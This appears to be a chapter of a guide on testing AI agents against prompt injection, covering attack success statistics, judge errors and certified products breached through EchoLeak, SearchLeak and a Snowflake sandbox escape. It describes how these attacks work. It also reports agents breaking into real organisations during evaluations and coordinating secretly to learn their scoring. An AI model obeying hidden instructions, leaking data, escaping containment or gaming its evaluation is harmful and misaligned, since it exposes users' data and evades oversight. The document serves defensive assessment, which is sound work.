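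Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, even though the attack success rate was only 0.5%. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while most outsiders would know less. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

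They then replayed a selection of successful attacks, and many failed the second time against the same model. The mail assistant's developers should therefore try more than once to reproduce a leak before they reject the finding, and the tester should give them the complete logs. They also replayed attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with little time should start with attacks that have beaten strong models.

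CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks. A company can't easily let hundreds of strangers attack its own mail assistant, but it can use a model that has been through a recent competition and spend its own budget testing the parts it built.

### Results on 2026 models

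Current models resist old attacks very well. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a single attempt with AgentDojo's usual kind of attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% against Claude Opus 5 and never against Gemini 3.7 Flash. This makes careless attacks much less likely to work, but it also means a consultancy can run AgentDojo on almost any product with a leading model and get a nearly perfect score, even if the client has done nothing to protect it.

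In the same experiment, when the attacks aimed at a wrong result close to what the user had asked for instead of an unrelated action, success on a single attempt rose to 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.4% for Claude Opus 5. For the mail assistant, the equivalent might be a reply to the right customer with the wrong bank account number, which a suite that tests only for unrelated actions would miss.

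By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competitions were also becoming less effective, with success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind investigated whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make the model call an unrelated but usually harmless tool. For instance, the attacker might have to get the model to record someone's blood pressure while it was booking a tutoring session.

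Sixteen AI agents in eight teams then looked for an attack that worked. They shared notes and their best attempts, and had up to 320 tries per scenario between them. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most advanced model, as the attacker, they succeeded in 34% of scenarios against another copy of the same model. They succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against the other six models, and in 99% against the three with freely available weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

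The choice of attacker made a large difference. Over the first 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in almost every scenario, but failed in 13% when the attacker was another Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers also improved when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Starting without any known strategies, Gemini 4 Argon defeated Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios, and in 95% when it could save each successful approach for later use. A report on an automated test should therefore name the attacking model and say what strategies it had, since next year's attacker may do much better against the same assistant.

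Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with filters and other defences outside the model switched off, so it does not describe a Google product as customers use it. They also chose harmless goals so that a model could not protect itself by recognising that an action was dangerous. In a smaller trial with those defences switched on, an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, failed in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, though the attacker was the weaker GLM-5.3. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone.

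Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The best type of attack worked on 8.8% of the harmful requests for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. Nearly all the successes came from attacks that an attacking model rewrote after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions. A tester who can't run a long search can still try that many revisions. Stopping early would have been more misleading for prompt injection, where success against Gemini 4 Argon more than doubled between the 150th try and the end of the search.

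Buyers should be wary of the claim that a newer model makes testing unnecessary. According to *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, but the smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops before it reaches the hostile email cannot leak anything, so the tester should report how many runs finished.

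Gray Swan's contest now runs regularly, with several rounds in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against production agents, including the software around their models. Results from this kind of test are closer to what a client needs to know, because an attacker will face the whole product.

### What a test of the model alone misses

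Suppose the provider of the mail assistant's model publishes an excellent result from one of these competitions. The result does not cover the contractor's access to the document store or the assistant's permission to send mail to any address, because the provider was not involved in either. A model that follows only one hidden instruction in a thousand can still leak the salary file if the mail server doesn't block the message.

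In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. They recommend starting with the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards to the ways of causing it. For the mail assistant, that means asking how the salary file could leave the company, without assuming that the model must be the weak point.

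In one operation, the team tested a video-processing application that used generative AI and found a flaw in its old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A test of the model would not have found the flaw, because the attack didn't involve the model.

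In another operation, the testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions the application had. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and the script sent out private user data. A tester who examined only the model might have considered the first step a minor disclosure, because its importance depended on the application's ability to run code and on the data that the code could reach.

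Tests of the model alone can also exaggerate a problem. If the mail assistant cannot open links, an attack that relies on a link will fail even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly point out that if a small model cannot decode a disguised message, it cannot follow an instruction hidden in it, so testing for this may be a waste of time.

An attacker can also try to plant an instruction in the notes that some agents keep between sessions. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule about favouring a brand and refused to act on it, but left it to the user to delete the rule, so it remained for later sessions. A test that ended with the refusal would have recorded a pass, so a better test would open a new session the next day and check both the notes and the agent's behaviour.

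Bullwinkel and colleagues automate much of this work with PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that can generate attacks, disguise them and score the answers. It lets the team try far more variations than people could by hand and helps them estimate how often a failure occurs. But they still rely on people to choose the risks and design attacks on the whole system, and on specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

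The main test of the mail assistant should therefore run on a copy with the same permissions, filters, document connections and mail rules as the one staff use. If the copy leaks a file, the testers can examine the model separately to find out which part failed.

### The charge of security theatre

A red-team exercise can use the right methods and still give the client little useful information. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent AI industry exercises and the research on them, and found no agreement on what red teaming involves or what role it should have in regulation. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display of security that gives little protection. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

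A company might announce that outside experts have red-teamed its assistant, without saying what the experts were trying to do, how long they had, what access they had or whether anyone fixed what they found. Customers may take the announcement as a guarantee. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the wider system of people and technology around them.

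Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming and answer part of it. They distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on common data but cannot discover kinds of harm missing from those data. Their method also requires testers to record, for each finding, the system, the person they imitated, the steps they took, the weakness and the result, so another engineer can follow those steps. They see testing as part of a cycle of attack and repair that raises an attacker's costs, and do not claim that it makes a product safe.

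This is a good defence of exercises that find something. The FFmpeg flaw was real, whatever one thinks of the term "red teaming", and the developers fixed it. But Microsoft's team is describing its own work, and five case studies from more than 80 operations are not enough to tell how often such exercises succeed.

The criticism by Feffer and colleagues remains strong when the testers find nothing. Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence secure, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. A report that the testers found nothing is therefore only as reliable as their attempt. A client could check the attempt by leaving a known weakness in the test copy, such as a folder with the wrong permissions, without telling the testers. If they miss it, the client has little reason to trust their clean report on everything else.

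### Authorisation and isolation

Attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the attacker means to help. The company should give its testers written permission that names the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack, and a person who can stop the test at any hour. Testing outside services also requires their owners' agreement. Nasr and colleagues explained the purpose and scope of their competition to all the providers whose models they used.

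The test copy of the mail assistant also needs to be unable to do real damage. If an attack works, the assistant may send a file to a stranger or save a hostile instruction in the document store that staff use. The testers can avoid this with invented employees, harmless marked files and a stand-in mail server that applies the company's rules but delivers nothing outside the company. When CAISI tested whether an agent would run a program from an untrusted address, the agent worked in a container, a separate software environment that stood in for the user's computer. A container does not by itself keep an agent off the internet, so the testers also have to restrict its network access.

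Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed what can happen when isolation fails. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious package Mythos 5 published on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

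The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

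In those evaluations, the models were instructed to break into things, whereas the mail assistant is the target. But a consultancy that uses an automated search also runs an attacking model, and the same kind of accident could happen if that model can use tools and reach the internet. The attacking model should also have no access to the scoring program or its records.

Before the first attack, the testers should try to get out of the test environment themselves. From inside it, they can try to open an outside website, send a message to an address they own, upload a package and log in to the company's real document store. If any of these attempts works, they should fix the environment before attacking. They should also repeat the checks whenever somebody changes the environment's settings.

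## Working out what the test results support

Suppose both teams from the previous section test the company's mail assistant. The first sends its fifty copied emails six times each, for 300 attempts, and no marked file gets out. The second spends a week rewriting its emails and gets a marked file out in 12 of 200 attempts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so the first team reports 0% and the second 6%. These numbers are invented, but the gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system were much larger in the previous section's experiments. Both teams may have counted correctly, but what the company can conclude depends on how each team defined an attempt and a success, how it chose its attacks, and how many tries a real attacker would get.

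### What counts as an attempt and a success

An attempt can be a single email, a conversation in which the attacker responds to each refusal, or a whole scenario in which the attacker tries many emails. Suppose the second team's 200 emails covered 20 scenarios, with ten emails for each, and the 12 successes came from eight scenarios. The team could accurately report either that 6% of emails succeeded or that the assistant failed in 40% of scenarios.

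*GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results for GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1 and in 0.05% of direct injection attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the two figures cover different types of attack and count different things, they can't be used to calculate how much more secure the newer model is. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so the 0.05% is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

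Success needs an equally exact definition. The mail assistant might find the salary file, attach it to a draft or send it, but the company counts the attack as successful only if the assistant sends the file. The non-profit FAR.AI used a much stricter definition in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" only if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 attacks it tried on each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests would not have counted, so this result does not show that the two models refused every request.

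A judge, as researchers call it, must then decide whether each attempt met the definition. The judge can be a person, a program that searches the mail log for the marked file, or another language model that reads the assistant's answers.

### No successes in 300 attempts

The first team's 0% does not show that the true rate is zero. If each attempt independently had a probability r of success, all 300 would fail with probability (1 − r)^300. To get an upper bound, the assessor finds the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

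(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests like this one would produce at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

A 1% success rate per email can still be too high, because an attacker could email a hundred employees on the same morning. With 100 independent tries at 1% each, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The first team's clean result is therefore compatible with an assistant that would probably leak a file in such an attack. To bring the 63% down to 5%, the team would need about 5,800 test attempts without a success.

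The bound also assumes 300 independent attempts, but the team sent each of fifty emails six times, so the attempts were not fully independent. If an email that fails once always fails, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is 5.8%, the figure for fifty attempts. The right bound is probably between the figures for 50 and 300 attempts, since a language model's answers vary. Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating the run and using the combined results as a rough benchmark. This reduces the effect of variation in the answers but does not make up for a narrow choice of emails.

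Even a correct calculation covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. For the first team, that means more emails from the same public collection. The 1% does not apply to an email from someone who has studied the assistant. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed an experiment in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, for which the formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%. He still advised against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

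FAR.AI's search found a universal jailbreak for roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on two other models, and FAR.AI reported the cost for those as more than $14,200. That figure is more informative than "0%" because it shows readers how much FAR.AI spent before stopping. It is still the cost of only one method, built from publicly documented techniques.

### Twelve successes in 200 attempts

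The second team's 6% is also an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a range for a percentage, gives about 3.5% to 10.2% at the 95% level. An attacker with ten independent tries at 6% would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. Across the interval, that probability runs from 30% to 66%, so a report should give this range as well as the 46%.

The company should not combine the two teams' results. The combined success rate would be 2.4% (12 successes in 500 attempts), but this is not the success rate of any attacker, and the company could halve it by rerunning the fixed suite enough times.

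The calculation for ten tries is also unreliable when the attacker learns. Suppose the second team's first 140 emails all failed while it was working out what the filter looked for, and all 12 successes came from the last 60, a success rate of 20%. An attacker who started from those later emails would have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries, almost twice the 46%. The team should report when it first succeeded and how often it succeeded afterwards, as well as the average.

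Repeated tries can also help an attacker less than the calculation implies. If the mail server blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the other seven never arrive. If the filter always recognises a certain sentence, sending it again won't get it through.

### Measured success over repeated attempts

Some developers publish how success grows with the number of attempts, so assessors can compare the calculation with real results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark of 1,130 indirect injections across 28 scenarios. The injections were selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic estimates the probability that an attacker finds a successful injection within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives similar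 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Calculated success, assuming independence | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
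| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The calculated success rate is too high in every row, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack always worked in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, the success rate would be 10% after either one attempt or fifteen, but the calculation would give 79% for fifteen.

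Anthropic's tests with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, show that successful attacks can be spread unevenly across scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking. All of these successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In coding, the overall rate was almost the same, at 0.56%, but the successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios. A company choosing a model needs to know the overall success rate, how many scenarios had successful attacks, and whether those scenarios resemble its own use.

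The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, either change could be due to chance.

Even so, the company can't assume that the calculation is an overestimate for the mail assistant. The attacks in Anthropic's benchmark did not change in response to the model, whereas Google DeepMind's attacking agents did much better in their later tries. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt. The company can get a better estimate by having its testers record success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts for each scenario.

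### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect on the reported rate:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

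False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because almost every attempt is a failure that the judge could wrongly flag as a success. Suppose 1% of attacks on the mail assistant succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes and 3% of the failures. The expected reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3.9%, almost four times the true rate.

Missed successes matter more when a test finds no leaks. If the first team's judge recognised only 70% of leaks, the team's upper bound would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. A judge that read only the assistant's replies, and not the mail log, could miss far more leaks.

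A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough to rule out these problems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures as successes, so the expected reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the expected reported rate is 60%. A buyer would think the first system was safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

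Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. They cite a study in which the judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The mail assistant's testers could measure these errors by having two people check all 12 successes and a random sample of the failures. The mail log also needs checking, because a program that searched only for the attached file would miss the leak if the assistant pasted the salaries into the body of an email.

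### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if, first, they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and, second, each test measures its quantity accurately. To show how published studies fail the first condition, they use a comparison of two jailbreaks, Generation Exploitation and GCG, which had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The rate for Generation Exploitation was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the rate for GCG was based on a single answer. A model that gives a harmful answer just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 tries.

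Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, they got at least one answer that counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

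Results for a single commercial model can vary just as widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI added to its system card in August. They appear here beside the results from Anthropic and FAR.AI.

| Tester | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
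| OpenAI | Indirect injections | 3.77% on average |
| Anthropic | Indirect injections from a competition, one attempt | 3.1% |
| Anthropic | The same injections, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks for dangerous requests | None found in 1,500 attacks |

All of these figures may be correct. A salesperson could cite the first and a competitor the fourth. The second and third look consistent, but OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

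Even Anthropic's own comparison has problems, because Anthropic tested Claude models without additional safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants in the competition had developed attacks against that model. Buyers often can't make a better comparison from published documents. VentureBeat surveyed what developers had released by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini models.

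Having one organisation test every model removes some of these differences. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than Claude Opus 4.6 with single prompts (2.7% against 3.6%), but more often in conversations (24.7% against 16.2%). Cisco ran 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. If it counted each conversation as one attempt, the 95% ranges are roughly 17% to 34% for GPT-5.4 and 10% to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference in conversations could be chance. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode had a much clearer effect, cutting the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn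 AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the mode is off by default, so a buyer could easily read the result with reasoning on and deploy the model with it off.

Gray Swan now runs a public tracker that measures every developer's models the same way, by the probability that at least one of 15 indirect injections works. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. A gap that large is useful for choosing between models, but less so for estimating how often an attack on a finished product would succeed, since Google DeepMind's own attacking agents, with many more tries, defeated Gemini 4 Argon far more often. A company comparing two mail assistants should have the same team attack both, with the same goals, budget and judge, and with the settings its staff would use.

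### The NIST proof about guardrails

No number of failed attacks can bring the upper bound down to zero. Some vendors go further and cite a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's attack catalogue, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and NIST made the same claim when it announced the proof on June 9, 2026. Check Point, a security company, argued in July 2026 that the proof provides a mathematical basis for continuous red teaming, a service it sells.

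The theorem in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is narrower than that. It makes these assumptions:

- The system accepts text prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
- A policy blocks some prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
- A checker is a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.

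The theorem is that every such checker has some true statement about the blocked prompts that it can never confirm, whatever proof it receives. The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a particular blocked prompt is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

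If the checker could confirm the statement for one of the blocked prompts, someone could write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a pair, then outputs the prompt from that pair. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n bits. It would output a prompt that, according to the confirmed statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

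Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails would catch it, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A policy that blocks every prompt satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, yet no attack could get through. Such a system would be useless, but the theorem does not require the system to be useful. A second theorem, for prompts of limited length, uses the same statement about program length and has the same gap.

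NIST advises defenders to keep looking for new attacks, update their defences and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, and the experiments with adaptive attackers support it better than the theorem does. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that works. It also doesn't give a success rate, so an assessor cannot use it to decide whether the mail assistant would leak a file within ten tries or ten million. The second team's 12 successes are much better evidence on that question.

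## Weighing the certificate against the record of attacks

Microsoft 365 Copilot gained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025, while Microsoft was still repairing a flaw that let an outsider steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. Researchers have since broken other AI products from certified companies. These cases show that certification does not guarantee a secure product. Testing whether certified products are harder to break than others requires comparing the two, and most such comparisons concern older security standards.

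### EchoLeak

Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can read an employee's email and any files the employee has permission to open. It therefore resembles the hypothetical mail assistant in the earlier sections, except that Copilot could not send mail by itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the account by Aim Labs, the security researchers who found it.

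The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. The instructions make Copilot write confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

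Microsoft had foreseen parts of this attack and had safeguards against them. The last column of the table is a guess at what an auditor could have found in good order for each one. It does not describe the actual audit.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it | What an auditor could have found |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The email read like ordinary business text | A treatment for a recognised risk, with an owner and test records |
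| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link | A design document, and successful tests with the usual kind of link |
| A rule that images may load only from approved addresses | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address | The approved list, and a record of who authorised it |

Reddy and Gujral's first recommendation is to keep text from outsiders strictly separate from internal material in the model's input. Microsoft could have documented its decision to mix the two, and an auditor could have confirmed that the right person had approved it.

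Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. On March 25, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced that the certificate covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems surfaced in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* confirms that Microsoft finished the patch that month. The flaw was therefore present in a certified product for at least several weeks, and Microsoft had known about it for about two months when it announced the certificate.

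Mastermind, which the International Accreditation Service had accredited, issued the certificate. According to Microsoft, the consultancy EY had already assessed Copilot against the standard.

It was also a serious flaw, scoring 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities. But Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which could mislead readers. Researchers demonstrated the attack on a product in everyday use, but Microsoft reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

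The auditors may have done their job properly. If Microsoft recorded the report from Aim Labs, assigned it to someone, repaired the flaw and checked the repair, its staff were doing what clauses 8 and 10 require. An auditor might still have asked why the April fix failed, since clause 8.3 requires the organisation to verify that its treatments work. Bell notes that customers can find the certificate and audit report on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal, so they can check whether the auditors looked at EchoLeak.

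### A clean audit and a similar flaw

The auditors returned in March 2026, nine months after Aim Labs published its findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditors recorded no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. Microsoft called the audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes it as a surveillance audit, which fits a three-year certificate better. Microsoft also added Copilot Studio to the certified management system.

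*SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on June 15, describes another way to steal data through Copilot. The attack starts with a link to Microsoft's website. The link contains a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions, so clicking the link could make Copilot search an employee's mailbox for security codes. Copilot then put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such images harmless, but it took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already tried to load the image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the list of approved addresses and passed the information to the attacker.

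The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its CVSS score was a medium 6.5 because the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed it and found no evidence of malicious use. The flaw was in Copilot Enterprise Search, which Varonis treats as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, so the certificate very probably covers it. Varonis does not say when it reported the flaw, and the published accounts do not show whether the flaw existed when the auditors visited in March.

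In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an image loaded automatically, and a Microsoft service on the approved list fetched an address the attacker had chosen. Clause 10.2 requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity to determine whether similar ones exist or could occur. An auditor could therefore have asked whether Microsoft had checked the other approved services after EchoLeak. Microsoft might have answered that EchoLeak was a software bug and not a failure to meet the standard, in which case the clause would not strictly apply. A customer has good reason to ask the same question even if the clause does not apply.

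A customer's own settings also affect how much an attacker can steal. Copilot can reach whatever the employee using it can reach, and Collab365 points out that the certificate does not cover the permissions in any customer's account. If a company lets all its staff open the salary folder, an attack on any of them could expose the folder.

### Snowflake's coding agent

The data company Snowflake is another certified vendor with a vulnerable AI product. Its Cortex Code CLI is a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer and can work with the company's databases. Snowflake released it on February 2, 2026, and three days later the security firm PromptArmor reported a serious flaw.

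PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes the attack, which begins when a developer asks the agent for help with open-source software from the internet. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the software's documentation. The agent was supposed to ask the developer before running a risky command, but its checking system missed commands nested in a certain way inside harmless ones. The agent could also request to run a command outside the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it, and with the approval step bypassed, nothing stopped the command from running there. The agent could then download a malicious program that used the developer's stored login to copy or delete the company's data.

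The attack worked about half the time, so a tester who tried it once had about an even chance of missing the flaw. In one run, the main agent warned the developer not to run the malicious command after a subordinate agent had already carried it out. Snowflake fixed the flaw on February 28. GCVE's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, records no known exploitation.

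It is harder to establish whether the certificate covered this agent. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) runs from April 23, 2025 to April 22, 2028, so it was valid at the time. It covers the management system that supports "the Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services", under a Statement of Applicability dated January 29, 2025, a year before the agent's release, and does not name Cortex Code. Snowflake might count the agent as part of those services, but the agent runs on the customer's computer, and Snowflake (2026) announced three weeks after the release that teams without a Snowflake account could also subscribe. The case therefore shows that a certified company released a vulnerable AI product, but citing it as the failure of a certified product would first require Snowflake to confirm the scope.

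Schellman states in its conditions for the certificate that its audits are not designed to detect or prevent acts that could lead to a breach, and that nobody should read the certificate as "a guarantee or assurance" against breaches. It also forbids using the certificate to label products or services. A salesperson who offers the certificate as proof that a Snowflake product is secure is claiming more than Schellman does.

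### What the cases can prove

EchoLeak alone is enough to refute the claim that a product with a certified management system must be safe from attack, so the other attacks add little.

None of them shows that certification is useless. Products outside the certificates have serious flaws too, including Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* does not list it among the services in scope. Varonis has broken it at least twice. According to The Next Web, the first attack, Reprompt, stole data with one click, much as SearchLeak did. The second, CoSnitch, scored 8.8 on CVSS. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the researchers learned how to get past Copilot Personal's defences by repeatedly asking it why it had blocked an action.

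| Flaw | Product | In the certificate's scope? | Reported to the vendor | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Not on Microsoft's list | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Cortex Code flaw | Snowflake's coding agent | Not established | February 5, 2026 | February 28, 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | Very probably | Not published | By June 15, 2026 |

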